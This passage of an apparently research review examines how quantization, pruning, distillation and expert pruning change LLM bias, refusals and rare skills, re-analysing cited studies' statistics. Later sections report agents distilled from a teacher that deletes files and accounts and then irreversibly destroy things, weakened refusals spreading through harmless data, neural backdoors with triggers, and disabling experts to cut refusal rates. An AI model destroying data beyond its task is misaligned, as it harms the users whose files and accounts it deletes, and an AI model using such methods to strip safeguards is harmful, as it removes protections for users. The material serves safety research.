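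They checked each average score with a permutation test. If quantization made no difference, it wouldn't matter which answer in each pair came from the quantized model. The test swaps the answers at random within each pair, recalculates the change in the average, and repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of simulated changes at least as large as the real one.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers flip. Swapping two identical answers has no effect, so the test amounts to a coin toss for each flipped answer. If 55 flipped toward bias and 45 away from it, coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven 37% of the time. For a split of 65 to 35, the chance is about 1 in 300. The test can therefore find no significant change in the average however many answers flip, as long as the flips in each direction roughly balance.

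Before correcting for multiple tests, Hua and colleagues found that 17.8% of the average scores changed significantly, compared with the 5% expected by chance. After they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results, 11.4% of the scores still showed a significant change. Bias was about as likely to fall as to rise.

When the average bias score didn't change significantly, 13% to 14% of answers still flipped on BBQ and on a word-association test, and 21% flipped in a set of multi-turn conversations. The 21% figure is less certain because it depends on an AI judge. On three other free-text datasets, a human rater confirmed only 64% of the changes that this judge reported.

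About 2% of average scores changed significantly at eight bits, compared with 9% to 13% under the four 4-bit methods. Larger models were not consistently more stable than smaller ones.

### Answers near a tipping point

The best predictor of a flip was how uncertain the original model had been. Hua and colleagues measured this with normalized entropy. If the model gives probability p_k to each of K options:

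uncertainty = −Σ p_k log p_k ÷ log K

Uncertainty is 0 when the model is sure of one option and 1 when all are equally likely. On BBQ, 21% of the answers with uncertainty above 0.66 changed, compared with 6% of those below 0.33. On StereoSet, where the model picks a continuation for a sentence, the figures were 11% and 1%.

Most BBQ answers had an uncertainty of around 0.63, between those two cutoffs. The models gave "unknown" almost no probability, and a tie between the two remaining options has an uncertainty of log 2 ÷ log 3, or 0.63. Many of these "medium" answers were therefore nearly tied between two people, which would explain why 12% of them changed.

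The formula given earlier for lost refusals also applies here, so a flip becomes more likely as the preferred option's lead shrinks relative to the rounding error.

To test whether uncertainty causes flips, Hua and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5 0.5B to prefer "unknown" to the stereotyped answer, which made it more certain, and another to divide its probability evenly between the two. After they rounded the models to four bits, answers flipped more often the more uncertain the model had become. This supports a causal link, but the experiment used only the smallest model, and the training may have changed more than the model's uncertainty, as they acknowledge.

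### Could the group extremes be chance?

*Beyond Perplexity* (2024) had already reported that heavier compression affects protected groups unequally. In the most striking results from Hua and colleagues, biased answers on BBQ rose 18.6 points for questions about men and fell 14.1 points for those about short people.

The rise occurred in a 4-bit Qwen2.5 0.5B and the fall in a 4-bit Qwen2.5 14B, although the paper describes them as a spread of up to 33 points within the same model. Its BBQ results do include smaller opposite shifts within one model. Across the five quantized versions of Qwen2.5 14B, biased answers fell by 10.3 points for short people and rose by 11.0 points for Nigerians.

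In the same model, biased answers about women also rose, by 17.0 points, so an average over men and women would have shown the increase.

Hua and colleagues corrected for multiple tests on the average scores but apparently not on the group scores. For groups, they list the most extreme cases, each with its own 95% interval. The result for short people could easily be due to chance. It rests on 64 questions, and Qwen2.5 14B's quantized versions flipped on about 26% of them, or 17. A fall of 14.1 points would then mean 13 flips away from bias and four toward it. Seventeen coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 5% of the time, so 50 quantized models and, say, 20 groups of this size would produce about 50 such results by chance.

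The result for men is different. It is based on 732 questions and 286 flips, of which 211 were toward bias and 75 were away from it. A split that uneven would almost never occur by chance, even among thousands of comparisons.

Some of the other extreme results mean very little. In one free-text dataset, the share of biased answers about Asian people rose by 100 percentage points in one model, with an interval of 100 to 100. Each model's percentages for this group are multiples of one third, so they are probably based on only three usable answers each, although the table lists 60 questions.

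Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, looked for shifts in bias for particular groups that average scores hide. They tested 11 quantization and pruning methods on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. One of their tests, WinoBias, measures how strongly a model links male and female pronouns to stereotyped occupations. When they quantized Llama 3.1 8B to three bits with OmniQuant, this link strengthened by about six points for male pronouns and weakened by about four for female ones, while the overall score barely moved. Removing 15% of the layers strengthened it by about seven points for male pronouns and weakened it by about nine for female ones.

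A single drift could produce both changes. If compression made the model favor male pronouns or male-dominated jobs across the board, its answers would become more stereotyped in the male examples and less stereotyped in the female ones, and the average would hide this real change.

Their largest shifts are again selected extremes. Stereotyped answers about people with Down's syndrome rose from 37.5% to 75% in one pruned Qwen model, but the 95% interval for the change runs from −17 to +74 points. The percentages fit a group of 16 questions, in which case the rise is only six answers. For secretaries, the preference fell by 53 points in a pruned Llama, and the interval excludes zero. But that shift was selected from thousands of comparisons, since WinoBias covers 40 occupations and there are dozens of compressed models. Wu and colleagues caution that firm claims about subgroups need sample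 sizes and an analysis that accounts for this selection.

They also tested factual knowledge, where rare cases held up better than common ones, unlike the rare diseases in image classifiers. After they removed 5% of Llama's layers, it lost 19% of its correct answers about the least popular subjects and 38% to 40% of those about more popular ones. Obscure facts kept an above-average share of their original accuracy in 104 of 105 compressed models, and in 93 of 105 on a second dataset. One possible reason is that the obscure facts a model gets right are often guessable, such as the country of a town with a French name. The models also remained fairly confident in answers that had become wrong. Llama's median confidence in these answers was 0.5 to 0.6 after 4-bit quantization with GPTQ.

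### Two studies that found a rise

In May 2026, Rath and Maliakkal reported a systematic increase in bias in two papers. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* quantized Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5-mini to between eight and three bits. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* pruned Gemma 2 9B and the same Mistral and Phi models. Both studies asked each of 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions five times.

Their measure of bias was the share of answers that chose the stereotyped person. Hua and colleagues used BBQ's own score, which simplifies to:

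BBQ score = (stereotyped answers − answers naming the other person) ÷ all answers

A model that guesses at random scores 33% on the May papers' measure and zero on BBQ's. The table compares the two measures. Its last two columns are calculated from the published shares of stereotyped and "unknown" answers.

| Model | Version | Stereotyped | "Unknown" | Other person | BBQ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
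| Average of three | 16 bits | 17.5% | 76.4% | 6.1% | 11.4 |
| | 3 bits | 24.2% | 63.1% | 12.7% | 11.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Unpruned | 6.5% | 92.9% | 0.6% | 5.9 |
| | 70% pruned with Wanda | 33.2% | 33.7% | 33.1% | 0.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Unpruned | 28.2% | 60.5% | 11.3% | 16.9 |
| | 70% pruned with Wanda | 40.5% | 26.5% | 33.0% | 7.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Unpruned | 14.9% | 79.8% | 5.3% | 9.6 |
| | 70% pruned with Wanda | 38.1% | 27.0% | 34.9% | 3.2 |

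The quantized models answered "unknown" less often, but the answers that replaced it were split about evenly between the two people. Average bias, by BBQ's score, didn't change. Rath and Maliakkal argue that a model that can no longer abstain falls back on stereotypes from its early training, but an even split looks more like guessing. Guessing is still a failure, because "unknown" is always the right answer to these questions. After 70% pruning, Gemma's answers almost exactly matched random choice, and its perplexity had risen from 8.9 to 67.7.

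The studies also started from different baselines. Rath and Maliakkal had the models reply with a single letter, and the original models chose "unknown" about three-quarters of the time. Hua and colleagues scored the full text of each option, and "unknown" received almost no probability. If a model already answers most questions correctly, rounding will mostly change its answers for the worse. At three bits, stereotyped answers fell from 95.8% to 70.6% on questions where the original model had nearly always given them. But it had never given them on about five times as many questions, so the total number of stereotyped answers rose.

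Between 6% and 21% of those previously unbiased questions drew at least one stereotyped answer at three bits. Rath and Maliakkal call this genuinely new bias, but five answers without a stereotype don't show that a model was confident. They sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which exaggerates small preferences. A model that assigns 70% probability to "unknown" and 30% to the stereotype would choose "unknown" about 94% of the time at that temperature, and would do so five times in a row about 75% of the time.

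Precision matters too, and Hua and colleagues tested nothing below four bits. At four bits, the models gave stereotyped answers to only 2.2% to 5.6% of the previously unbiased questions. The abstract of the quantization paper also reports that perplexity rose by under 3% at four bits for all three models, but its results table shows increases of 2.8% to 10.5%.

The clearest evidence of a real rise in bias comes from Mistral with half its weights removed by Wanda. Its stereotyped answers rose from 28.2% to 51.9%, well above chance, while perplexity rose by only 3.5%. "Unknown" answers declined steadily with sparsity, so they were at least as common at 50% sparsity as at 70%, which implies a BBQ score of at least 30, up from 16.9. But the same pruning left stereotyped answers almost unchanged in Gemma (6.5%) and Phi (14.4%), so Rath and Maliakkal's conclusion that better pruning methods carry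 more bias risk depends heavily on one model.

Other studies suggest that the direction of the shift depends on the model and the prompt. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) found that 3-bit quantization with AWQ raised Llama 3.1 8B's BBQ score from 3.8 to 13.0 but left Qwen2.5 14B's at 2.2. Most groups' scores moved together. On WinoBias, quantization generally changed the accuracy gap between men and women by less than three points.

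Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026), in *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, tested 50 quantized models and found fewer biased answers in 26. Twenty of these also said "unknown" more often when the text contained the answer, so at least part of the improvement may be excess caution. Bias changed in the same direction under all five wordings of the task in only 14 of the 50 models. Chance alone would produce about three, so some of the shifts are consistent, but a study that uses a single prompt can easily get the direction wrong.

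### Tipping points and dedicated parts

If compression removed a component dedicated to withholding judgment, the model should stop withholding judgment even where it had been confident, and nearly all the changes should go in the same direction. Answers the model was unsure about can change without the loss of such a component. Small errors anywhere in the network can change them in either direction, and the original model's uncertainty indicates which answers are at risk. Keeping a few important weights at full precision could preserve a dedicated component, but it would do little for uncertain answers if errors elsewhere were enough to change them.

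Rath and Maliakkal suggest that both mechanisms exist: quantization changes borderline answers, while Wanda removes a sparse set of weights that matter for withholding judgment but contribute little on ordinary text. Those weights would correspond to part B in the earlier example. Mistral's result at 50% sparsity fits this idea, but the researchers didn't locate the weights, and Mistral was also the model least inclined to say "unknown" before pruning. Adding random errors of the same size, as Kaya did for refusals, would help separate the explanations. If stereotyped answers rose by the same amount, Mistral's caution was probably fragile to begin with. If they didn't, researchers could restore the pruned weights in small groups to see whether a few bring the "unknown" answers back.

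## What does a distilled model lose that its task scores do not show?

A distilled model learns only the teacher behaviors that the chosen training inputs elicit. Distillation doesn't remove weights, so researchers have no removed weights to restore.

The training objective usually combines the correct answers with the teacher's predictions. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, use a standard form:

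loss = (1 − α) × (−log q(y)) + α × KL(p, q)

Here y is the correct next token, q is the student's prediction and p is the teacher's. The weight α is 0.5 in the main experiments, and training averages the loss over the examples. Suppose the teacher refuses 99% of harmful requests but the training data contain none. The loss then doesn't depend on how the student answers such requests, so training can change those answers without increasing it.

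Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, calls distillation a "lossy projection" for this reason. Wang proposes comparing teacher and student on the inputs where an ability matters, instead of inferring from similar benchmark scores that the student has kept it. Many studies compare the student with a different baseline, such as the same small network trained without a teacher. A student can do better than that network but worse than its teacher, or the reverse.

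### Rare and difficult classes

The early evidence comes from image classifiers. *Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) compared distilled students with identical networks trained only on the correct labels. In one ImageNet experiment, where teacher and student had the same 34-layer design, distillation raised the student's average accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy on its ten worst classes by 2.6 points.

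Rarity alone didn't determine which classes lost accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 equally common classes, distillation raised accuracy on the worst class by 3.3 points. When Lukasik and colleagues made the most common class 100 times as frequent as the rarest, distillation lowered worst-class accuracy by 1.5 points, although average accuracy rose by 2.2 points. But on a version of CIFAR-10 with the same imbalance, distillation raised worst-class accuracy by 4.4 points.

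The teacher's errors are a better explanation. The researchers sorted the classes of the uneven CIFAR-100 into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five groups, the teacher on average gave some wrong class a higher probability than the right one, and the student largely copied this error. Relying less on the teacher for classes it predicts poorly improved the student's performance on its worst classes and roughly preserved its overall gain.

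How much a student copies also depends on the *temperature*, a number T that divides the networks' raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. If a teacher scores one of two crab species three points above the other, their probabilities are 95% and 5% at T = 1, but 73% and 27% at T = 3. A higher temperature therefore gives the student more information about which classes the teacher scores similarly.

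In *What's Left After Distillation?*, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024) counted the ImageNet classes whose accuracy, relative to the overall average, differed significantly between networks. They trained five networks of each kind. As in the pruning study by Hooker and colleagues, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would differ significantly by chance alone.

| Temperature | Student's accuracy | Classes that differ from the same network trained alone | Classes that differ from the teacher |
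|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.93% | 77 | 314 |
| 5 | 69.85% | 190 | 218 |
| 10 | 70.83% | 408 | 86 |

The paper's headline figure, that distillation affects as many as 41% of classes, matches the 408 in the table, which measures how much the teacher changed the student. A developer replacing the teacher with the student needs the last column, which falls almost to chance. At T = 10, the student was still about five points less accurate than the teacher, but the loss was spread fairly evenly across classes. The trends did not continue at temperatures of 20 and above, where the teacher's probabilities are nearly uniform.

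Mohammadshahi and Ioannou also found that distillation can make a student fairer than its teacher. They measured the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between groups in how often a model gives a positive answer. For networks that detect smiles in CelebA portraits, the gap between age groups was 9.4 points in the teacher, 10.6 in the small network trained without a teacher and 8.9 in the student distilled at T = 10. The student's gap in error rates was smaller than the small network's, but not smaller than the teacher's.

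A smaller parity gap isn't always an improvement. In a test with artificial shapes, the teacher made no errors, so its gap of 3.64 points must be the true difference between the groups. The student's gap was smaller, at 3.10 points, only because it made mistakes. There is better evidence of improvement in a model that detects toxic posts. At T = 9, the student had smaller gaps between genders than its teacher by both measures, but a larger gap in error rates between races.

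### Harmless instructions and the chat format

Budathoki and colleagues tested whether chat models that already refuse harmful requests keep doing so when they learn ordinary tasks from a teacher model. They trained three small models, each with a larger teacher from the same family, on about 11,400 harmless instructions. One version of the training text included the special markers that normally separate the user's turn from the model's, and the other was plain text. The table gives compliance with harmful requests on two test sets, always measured in the chat format. The task score measures how much the answers overlap with reference answers.

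| Student | Training format | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before distillation | 26.7% | 12.2% | 19.8 |
| | Plain text | 27.4% | 29.8% | 24.8 |
| | Chat | 30.9% | 39.8% | 29.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Before distillation | 16.0% | 11.6% | 22.4 |
| | Plain text | 19.2% | 14.3% | 23.6 |
| | Chat | 51.4% | 19.6% | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Before distillation | 36.3% | 17.7% | 22.5 |
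| | Plain text | 34.9% | 17.8% | 24.0 |
| | Chat | 41.0% | 30.8% | 29.0 |

With the chat format, harmful compliance rose by 35.32 points for Gemma on SORRY-Bench and by 27.57 points for Llama on HarmBench, even though every task score improved. The higher task scores don't show that the students became more capable, because those scores partly reward matching the length and phrasing of the training answers.

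Gemma's drop in refusals is the more reliable of the two large drops. Its compliance on SORRY-Bench was between 38% and 53% in every version trained entirely in the chat format, including two that used other distillation loss functions and one trained without a teacher. Llama's HarmBench result varied much more. With the two other loss functions, its compliance was about 26% after chat training and 12.5% after plain-text training, which is close to where it started.

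The damage can also occur without distillation. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same instructions in the chat format, with no teacher, raised Gemma's compliance by 37.14 points, slightly more than distillation did. As in the earlier attempt to protect Llama 2 by freezing weights, harmless training data were enough to reduce refusals.

### Does the student's format drive the loss?

Budathoki and colleagues gave the teacher and student different formats and concluded that the student's format matters most. The table shows the change in harmful compliance, in points.

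| Student's format | Teacher's format | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | +3.1 | +0.6 | +17.6 |
| Plain | Chat | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Chat | Plain | +2.3 | +1.6 | +1.3 |
| Chat | Chat | +35.3 | +4.1 | +27.6 |

These results don't support an effect of the student's format independent of the teacher's. When the teacher used plain text, switching the student to the chat format slightly reduced Gemma's loss on SORRY-Bench and nearly eliminated Llama's on HarmBench. When the teacher used the chat format, the same switch produced the largest losses in the table. Llama's HarmBench losses were large only when the teacher and student used the same format, whether chat or plain text.

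Students with mismatched formats may simply have learned less. Half of their training objective came from the correct answers, and for Gemma, training on the correct answers alone caused the damage in the chat format. A teacher given a different format may have produced a conflicting training signal that limited what the student learned. The paper doesn't report these students' task scores, which would help test this explanation.

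Plain-text training also protects refusals less than it seems to. Budathoki and colleagues suggest training in plain text and deploying in the chat format. But when they tested students trained this way in plain text, compliance on SORRY-Bench had risen from 19.9% before distillation to 41.0% for Gemma, and by 13 to 15 points for Llama and Qwen. Much of the loss therefore shows up in the format used for training. Anyone who downloads the weights can use that format, though users of a hosted chatbot usually can't choose it.

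The researchers did not measure over-refusal, so some of the loss could come from a higher threshold for refusing. But the gap between average activations for harmful and harmless prompts along the refusal direction also shrank, by 52% in Gemma, 30% in Qwen and 9% in Llama, so Gemma, at least, may also have become worse at distinguishing the two.

The teachers may have contributed too. One of the paper's tables lists them as fine-tuned, and in a separate test, chat-format fine-tuning raised the 9-billion-parameter Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 12% to 46%. If a teacher had already stopped refusing many harmful requests, training on its answers to harmless instructions might have made the student refuse less too.

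### Can weak refusals spread through harmless answers?

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of transfer in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They weakened a teacher's refusals by subtracting its refusal direction at different strengths, then had it answer 1,000 harmless prompts. They trained one student on those answers and a control student on the unmodified teacher's answers to the same prompts. The table shows harmful compliance on 100 requests.

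| Strength of the subtraction | Llama 2 7B teacher | Its student | Qwen2.5 7B teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

They summarize the transfer as a ratio:

transfer = (student's compliance − control student's compliance) ÷ (teacher's compliance − unmodified teacher's compliance)

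At the strongest setting, this ratio is (60 − 6) ÷ (92 − 4), or 0.61, for Qwen and 0.32 for Llama. Llama's student changed little until its teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, whereas Qwen's student became steadily less safe.

The control rules out harmless training data alone as the cause, but not every ordinary explanation. A teacher with weakened refusals might also give fewer warnings or agree more eagerly, and a student could learn to comply from that visible style. König and colleagues didn't subtract a random direction for comparison, so any similar disturbance to the teacher might have weakened the student's refusals. All the transfer was within one model family.

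Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) found a similar effect in agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts, then had it perform tasks that didn't call for deletion. They discarded every record that mentioned deleting or used a similar word, and trained students on the rest. When a task could be done with or without a destructive action, the 8-billion-parameter Llama student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

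Some of that increase came from distillation in general. Dang and colleagues also trained a control student whose teacher had learned reversible actions, such as archiving, on the same tasks. When agents could investigate before acting, the control's extra destructiveness disappeared, but the main student still irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

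The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three training runs of the 8-billion-parameter student gave rates from 8.8% to 59.8% in the simpler test. The filter also removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's records but almost none of the controls'. Dang and colleagues note that such a filter can leave a pattern across the dataset that is not noticeable when records are checked one at a time.

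### Students that learn to reason

Developers also use distillation to teach smaller models to reason. According to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), DeepSeek trained its R1 distilled models on 800,000 samples curated with its larger R1 model and did not add the reinforcement learning stage that developers often use.

The loss of safety from this training varies. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compares six of these distilled models with the models they started from. Their accuracy in identifying risky content fell by only 2.17% on average, and additional safety training more than reversed the drop. But a model can recognize that a request is risky and still answer it.

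*OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that training Qwen2.5 models on a teacher's written reasoning weakened their existing safety training, and that the better reasoners tended to be less safe. One of the safer students, OpenThinker-7B, still gave harmful answers to 36.8% of HarmBench requests. It refused only 4.4% of harmless requests in XSTest, so it was fairly selective about what it refused.

The refusals that remain can be fragile. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that, for some prompts, whether an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 refused depended on the first sentence of its reasoning, even when different openings meant nearly the same thing. The same openings had similar effects in a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

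Adding a safe teacher's refusals to the training data doesn't always help. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on OpenAI o1-mini's responses to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. On a separate test set, o1-mini gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of prompts.

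| Student | Unsafe answers before | After training on all responses | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Llama's increase was not statistically significant, but the other two increases were. About a third of o1-mini's responses, including careful discussions of sensitive history, were neither plain refusals nor harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the students learned to engage with harmful requests without learning where to stop. Training only on simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they had been originally. But that dataset was also smaller, and the comparison lacks a random subset of the same size. A math test would have hinted at a problem in this case, since math scores fell by 5 to 8 points after training on all the responses.

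*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that ambiguous examples do harm. The researchers identified five risky patterns in the reasoning distilled to teach safety. Removing examples with four of the patterns didn't help. When they also removed examples of the fifth, "weak vacillation", harmful compliance in a 7-billion-parameter student fell from 45.0% to 21.0%, but the filtering left only 6.6% of the data.

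### Distillation as a repair

If distillation protects only what its data bring out, developers can restore refusals by including harmful requests and choosing a teacher that refuses them. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, used two teachers to repair models that had learned a skill from data mixed with harmful answers. The original model taught the student how to respond to harmful prompts, and the compromised model taught it the skill:

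harmful prompts: KL(original model, student)

task examples: KL(compromised model, student)

The compromised Llama 2 7B wrote database queries well but complied with 62% to 65% of harmful requests. In Llama's usual chat format, the repair lowered this to between 2.1% and 2.4%, close to the original model's 1.7%, with little change in query accuracy. In a minimal text format, the repaired models still complied with 19% to 28% of harmful requests, compared with 18.6% for the original, so the repair restored the original's weaknesses along with its refusals. These tests used the same format as the repair, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some risk remains if an attacker uses a different format.

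In other models, *ThinkSafe* (2026) found that training on answers from an outside teacher model consistently weakened reasoning, even when it improved safety. Its method therefore prompts a model to refuse and trains it on its own responses.

In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) also made a model its own teacher, by adding the model's refusal direction to its activations. They trained the original model to match this teacher on just 100 harmful prompts, applying the loss only to the 50 tokens most closely associated with refusing. Average harmful compliance across seven tests fell from 4.6% to 1.5% in Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 3.8% to 3.5% in Llama 3 8B. Average scores on five ability tests changed by less than a point in all four models they trained.

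The modified teacher also refuses harmless prompts, so its student might learn to refuse too much. None of the 12 main tests measures over-refusal directly. One of them compares the student's answers to ordinary instructions with a reference model's answers. On that test, the win rates of all four students were 0.9 to 2.0 points lower than before.

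## Do rare triggers and rare skills sit in parts that ordinary inputs leave idle?

A *backdoor* is a behavior planted in a network during training that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The network works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. If the backdoor depends on parts that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, pruning those parts should remove it with almost no effect on ordinary performance. But the same pruning would also remove any useful ability that depends on them.

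### Neurons that only the trigger activates

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) turned this idea into a defense. They reproduced three published backdoors in networks that recognize faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. The face network, for example, identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one particular person. Some neurons were dormant on inputs without the trigger and active when it was present.

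The defender doesn't need to know the trigger. Liu and colleagues ran clean inputs through each network and measured the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. They then deleted neurons, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy began to fall. The first deletions had no effect because those neurons were idle with or without the trigger. The backdoors stopped working abruptly once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone, while clean accuracy was still close to its original level. Finally, they retrained the pruned networks on clean data.

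| Network | Clean accuracy, before → after both steps | Backdoor success, no defense | After retraining only | After pruning and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 97.8% → 97.8% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 99.0% → 98.8% | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | 84.9% → 87.3% | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

The traffic-sign backdoor was harder to eliminate by this measure because any wrong reading of a sign with the trigger counted toward its success.

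Retraining alone often failed because a neuron that outputs zero on every clean example receives no gradient, so its weights don't change. This doesn't explain why retraining worked on the face network, though that network's backdoor neurons may not have been completely idle on clean faces.

Liu and colleagues also showed that a trigger can work through neurons that clean inputs use. When they pruned a face network with this kind of backdoor, clean accuracy fell below 23% before the backdoor stopped working. A trigger can make a neuron more or less active than usual, so the neuron's average activation on clean inputs need not reveal the backdoor. Retraining helped more in this case because clean data change the shared neurons. Idleness is therefore an unreliable sign of a backdoor, since many idle neurons had nothing to do with the backdoor and a backdoor can work without them.

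All three networks were convolutional, and Liu and colleagues caution that the defense may not work on other designs. But many language models use a mixture of experts, so they have parts that are completely idle on most inputs.

### Experts that the router seldom picks

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer replaces one large feed-forward network with many small ones, the experts. For each token, a router picks a few experts and adds up their outputs:

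layer output = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(x), summed over the experts the router picked

Here fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and wᵢ is the weight the router gives it. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of 48 layers, or 6,144 in total. Each token uses eight experts per layer, and the other 120 contribute nothing to it. *SAFEx* (Lai, Liao and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack called BadMoE that exploits rarely activated experts.

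The model still has to store every expert, so developers delete some to save memory. The simplest rule deletes those the router picks least often. According to Li and Xu, in *FN-Prune* (November 2026), frequency predicts the damage fairly well under moderate pruning. Their own score also measures what an expert contributes:

score = share of tokens that use the expert × average effect of removing it from those tokens

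This is still an average over all tokens, so a rarely used expert, like part B in the earlier example, can rank low even if the tokens that use it depend on it heavily. Li and Xu compute the averages on Wikipedia text, where the model may rarely use an expert that it needs for other kinds of input.

Song and Zheng (2026), in *RAZOR*, show how much it can matter which experts are removed. They removed half the experts from two models, selecting them either by frequency or by a score Song and Zheng devised. The table gives results on four of the nine tests and the average over all nine.

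| Test | GLM-4.7-Flash: original | By frequency | By RAZOR | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B: original | By frequency | By RAZOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math | 31.7 | 0.0 | 30.8 | 76.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
| Graduate-level knowledge | 38.5 | 15.7 | 33.7 | 62.8 | 41.1 | 49.2 |
| Tool use | 65.3 | 51.1 | 59.1 | 67.6 | 43.1 | 65.0 |
| Writing short programs | 79.9 | 54.9 | 73.2 | 91.5 | 89.6 | 92.1 |
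| Average of nine tests | 44.8 | 27.9 | 40.1 | 61.6 | 50.0 | 58.7 |

Frequency pruning eliminated GLM's ability to solve competition math problems, even though the calibration data included mathematics. The RAZOR version kept the same number of experts and nearly all of the math ability, so the frequency rule clearly deleted the wrong experts. The loss doesn't prove that a few rarely used experts held the skill, because competition problems take many steps and small errors can add up.

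Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*. They removed about half the experts from gpt-oss-20b without lowering its scores on math and knowledge tests. They chose which experts to remove by how well the remaining ones reproduced each layer's output on calibration text. English calibration text also worked well for six other languages, except under heavier pruning. They suggest that experts overlap because training usually includes a penalty that forces the router to spread tokens among them.

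However, some of the pruned models scored higher than the original, by up to five points on MMLU. The tests may not have drawn out everything the original model could do, and if so, they could also have missed abilities lost to pruning. Salim and colleagues acknowledge that general calibration text favors general experts over specialists. *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (2026) reports substantial losses in coding and math when pruning was calibrated on C4 web text, even with only a quarter of the experts removed.

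### Why a small contribution can be irreplaceable

RAZOR differs from frequency pruning in two ways. It averages the damage only over the tokens that use an expert, so rare use doesn't lower the score. It also asks how well the other experts can make up for the loss. When a model deletes an expert, it typically scales up the weights of the remaining ones so that they still add up to 1. If c is the original weighted mix, the layer's output changes by:

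damage = wᵢ ÷ (1 − wᵢ) × ‖fᵢ − c‖

If three equally weighted experts output 8, 3 and 10, their average is 7. Removing the 3 raises the average to 9, a change of 2. Removing the 10 changes it by 1.5, and removing the 8 changes it by only 0.5. Losing the expert with the smallest output therefore does the most harm, because it alone pulls the average down. The full RAZOR score also accounts for the router filling the empty place with its next choice.

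REAP, an earlier method, also averages only over the tokens routed to an expert, but it scores the size of the expert's weighted output. Its averages across the nine tests were 34.5 for GLM and 55.7 for Qwen, so it achieved more than half of RAZOR's improvement over frequency pruning. Much of the remaining improvement probably comes from RAZOR measuring whether an expert is replaceable.

### Are the experts behind refusal rarely used?

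There is little direct evidence, but it suggests that at least some of these experts are used often. Lai and colleagues counted how often the router picked each expert on harmful requests and on jailbreak versions of the same requests. They then disabled the experts that were consistently among the most used on the plain requests but not on the jailbreaks.

| Model | Experts disabled | Refusal rate |
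|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 93.6% → 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 87.4% → 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE 16B | 5 | 85.2% → 64.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 70.8% → 51.2% |

By design, this search finds only experts that the model uses often on harmful requests. Lai and colleagues also report that harmless requests activate experts in much the same pattern as plain harmful ones. Frequency pruning would therefore probably keep many of these experts. The search can't show whether refusals also depend on rarely used experts.

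Lai and colleagues didn't check whether the models kept their other abilities, or what happens when random experts are disabled. Those checks matter because Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that a few experts can be vital to everything a model does. Removing three specific experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its math score from 89.6% to 42.4%, while removing random ones made almost no difference. The closest thing to a control in *SAFEx* is a set of 15 experts that the researchers selected without checking for consistency across samples. Disabling those lowered Qwen3's refusal rate only to 86.6%.

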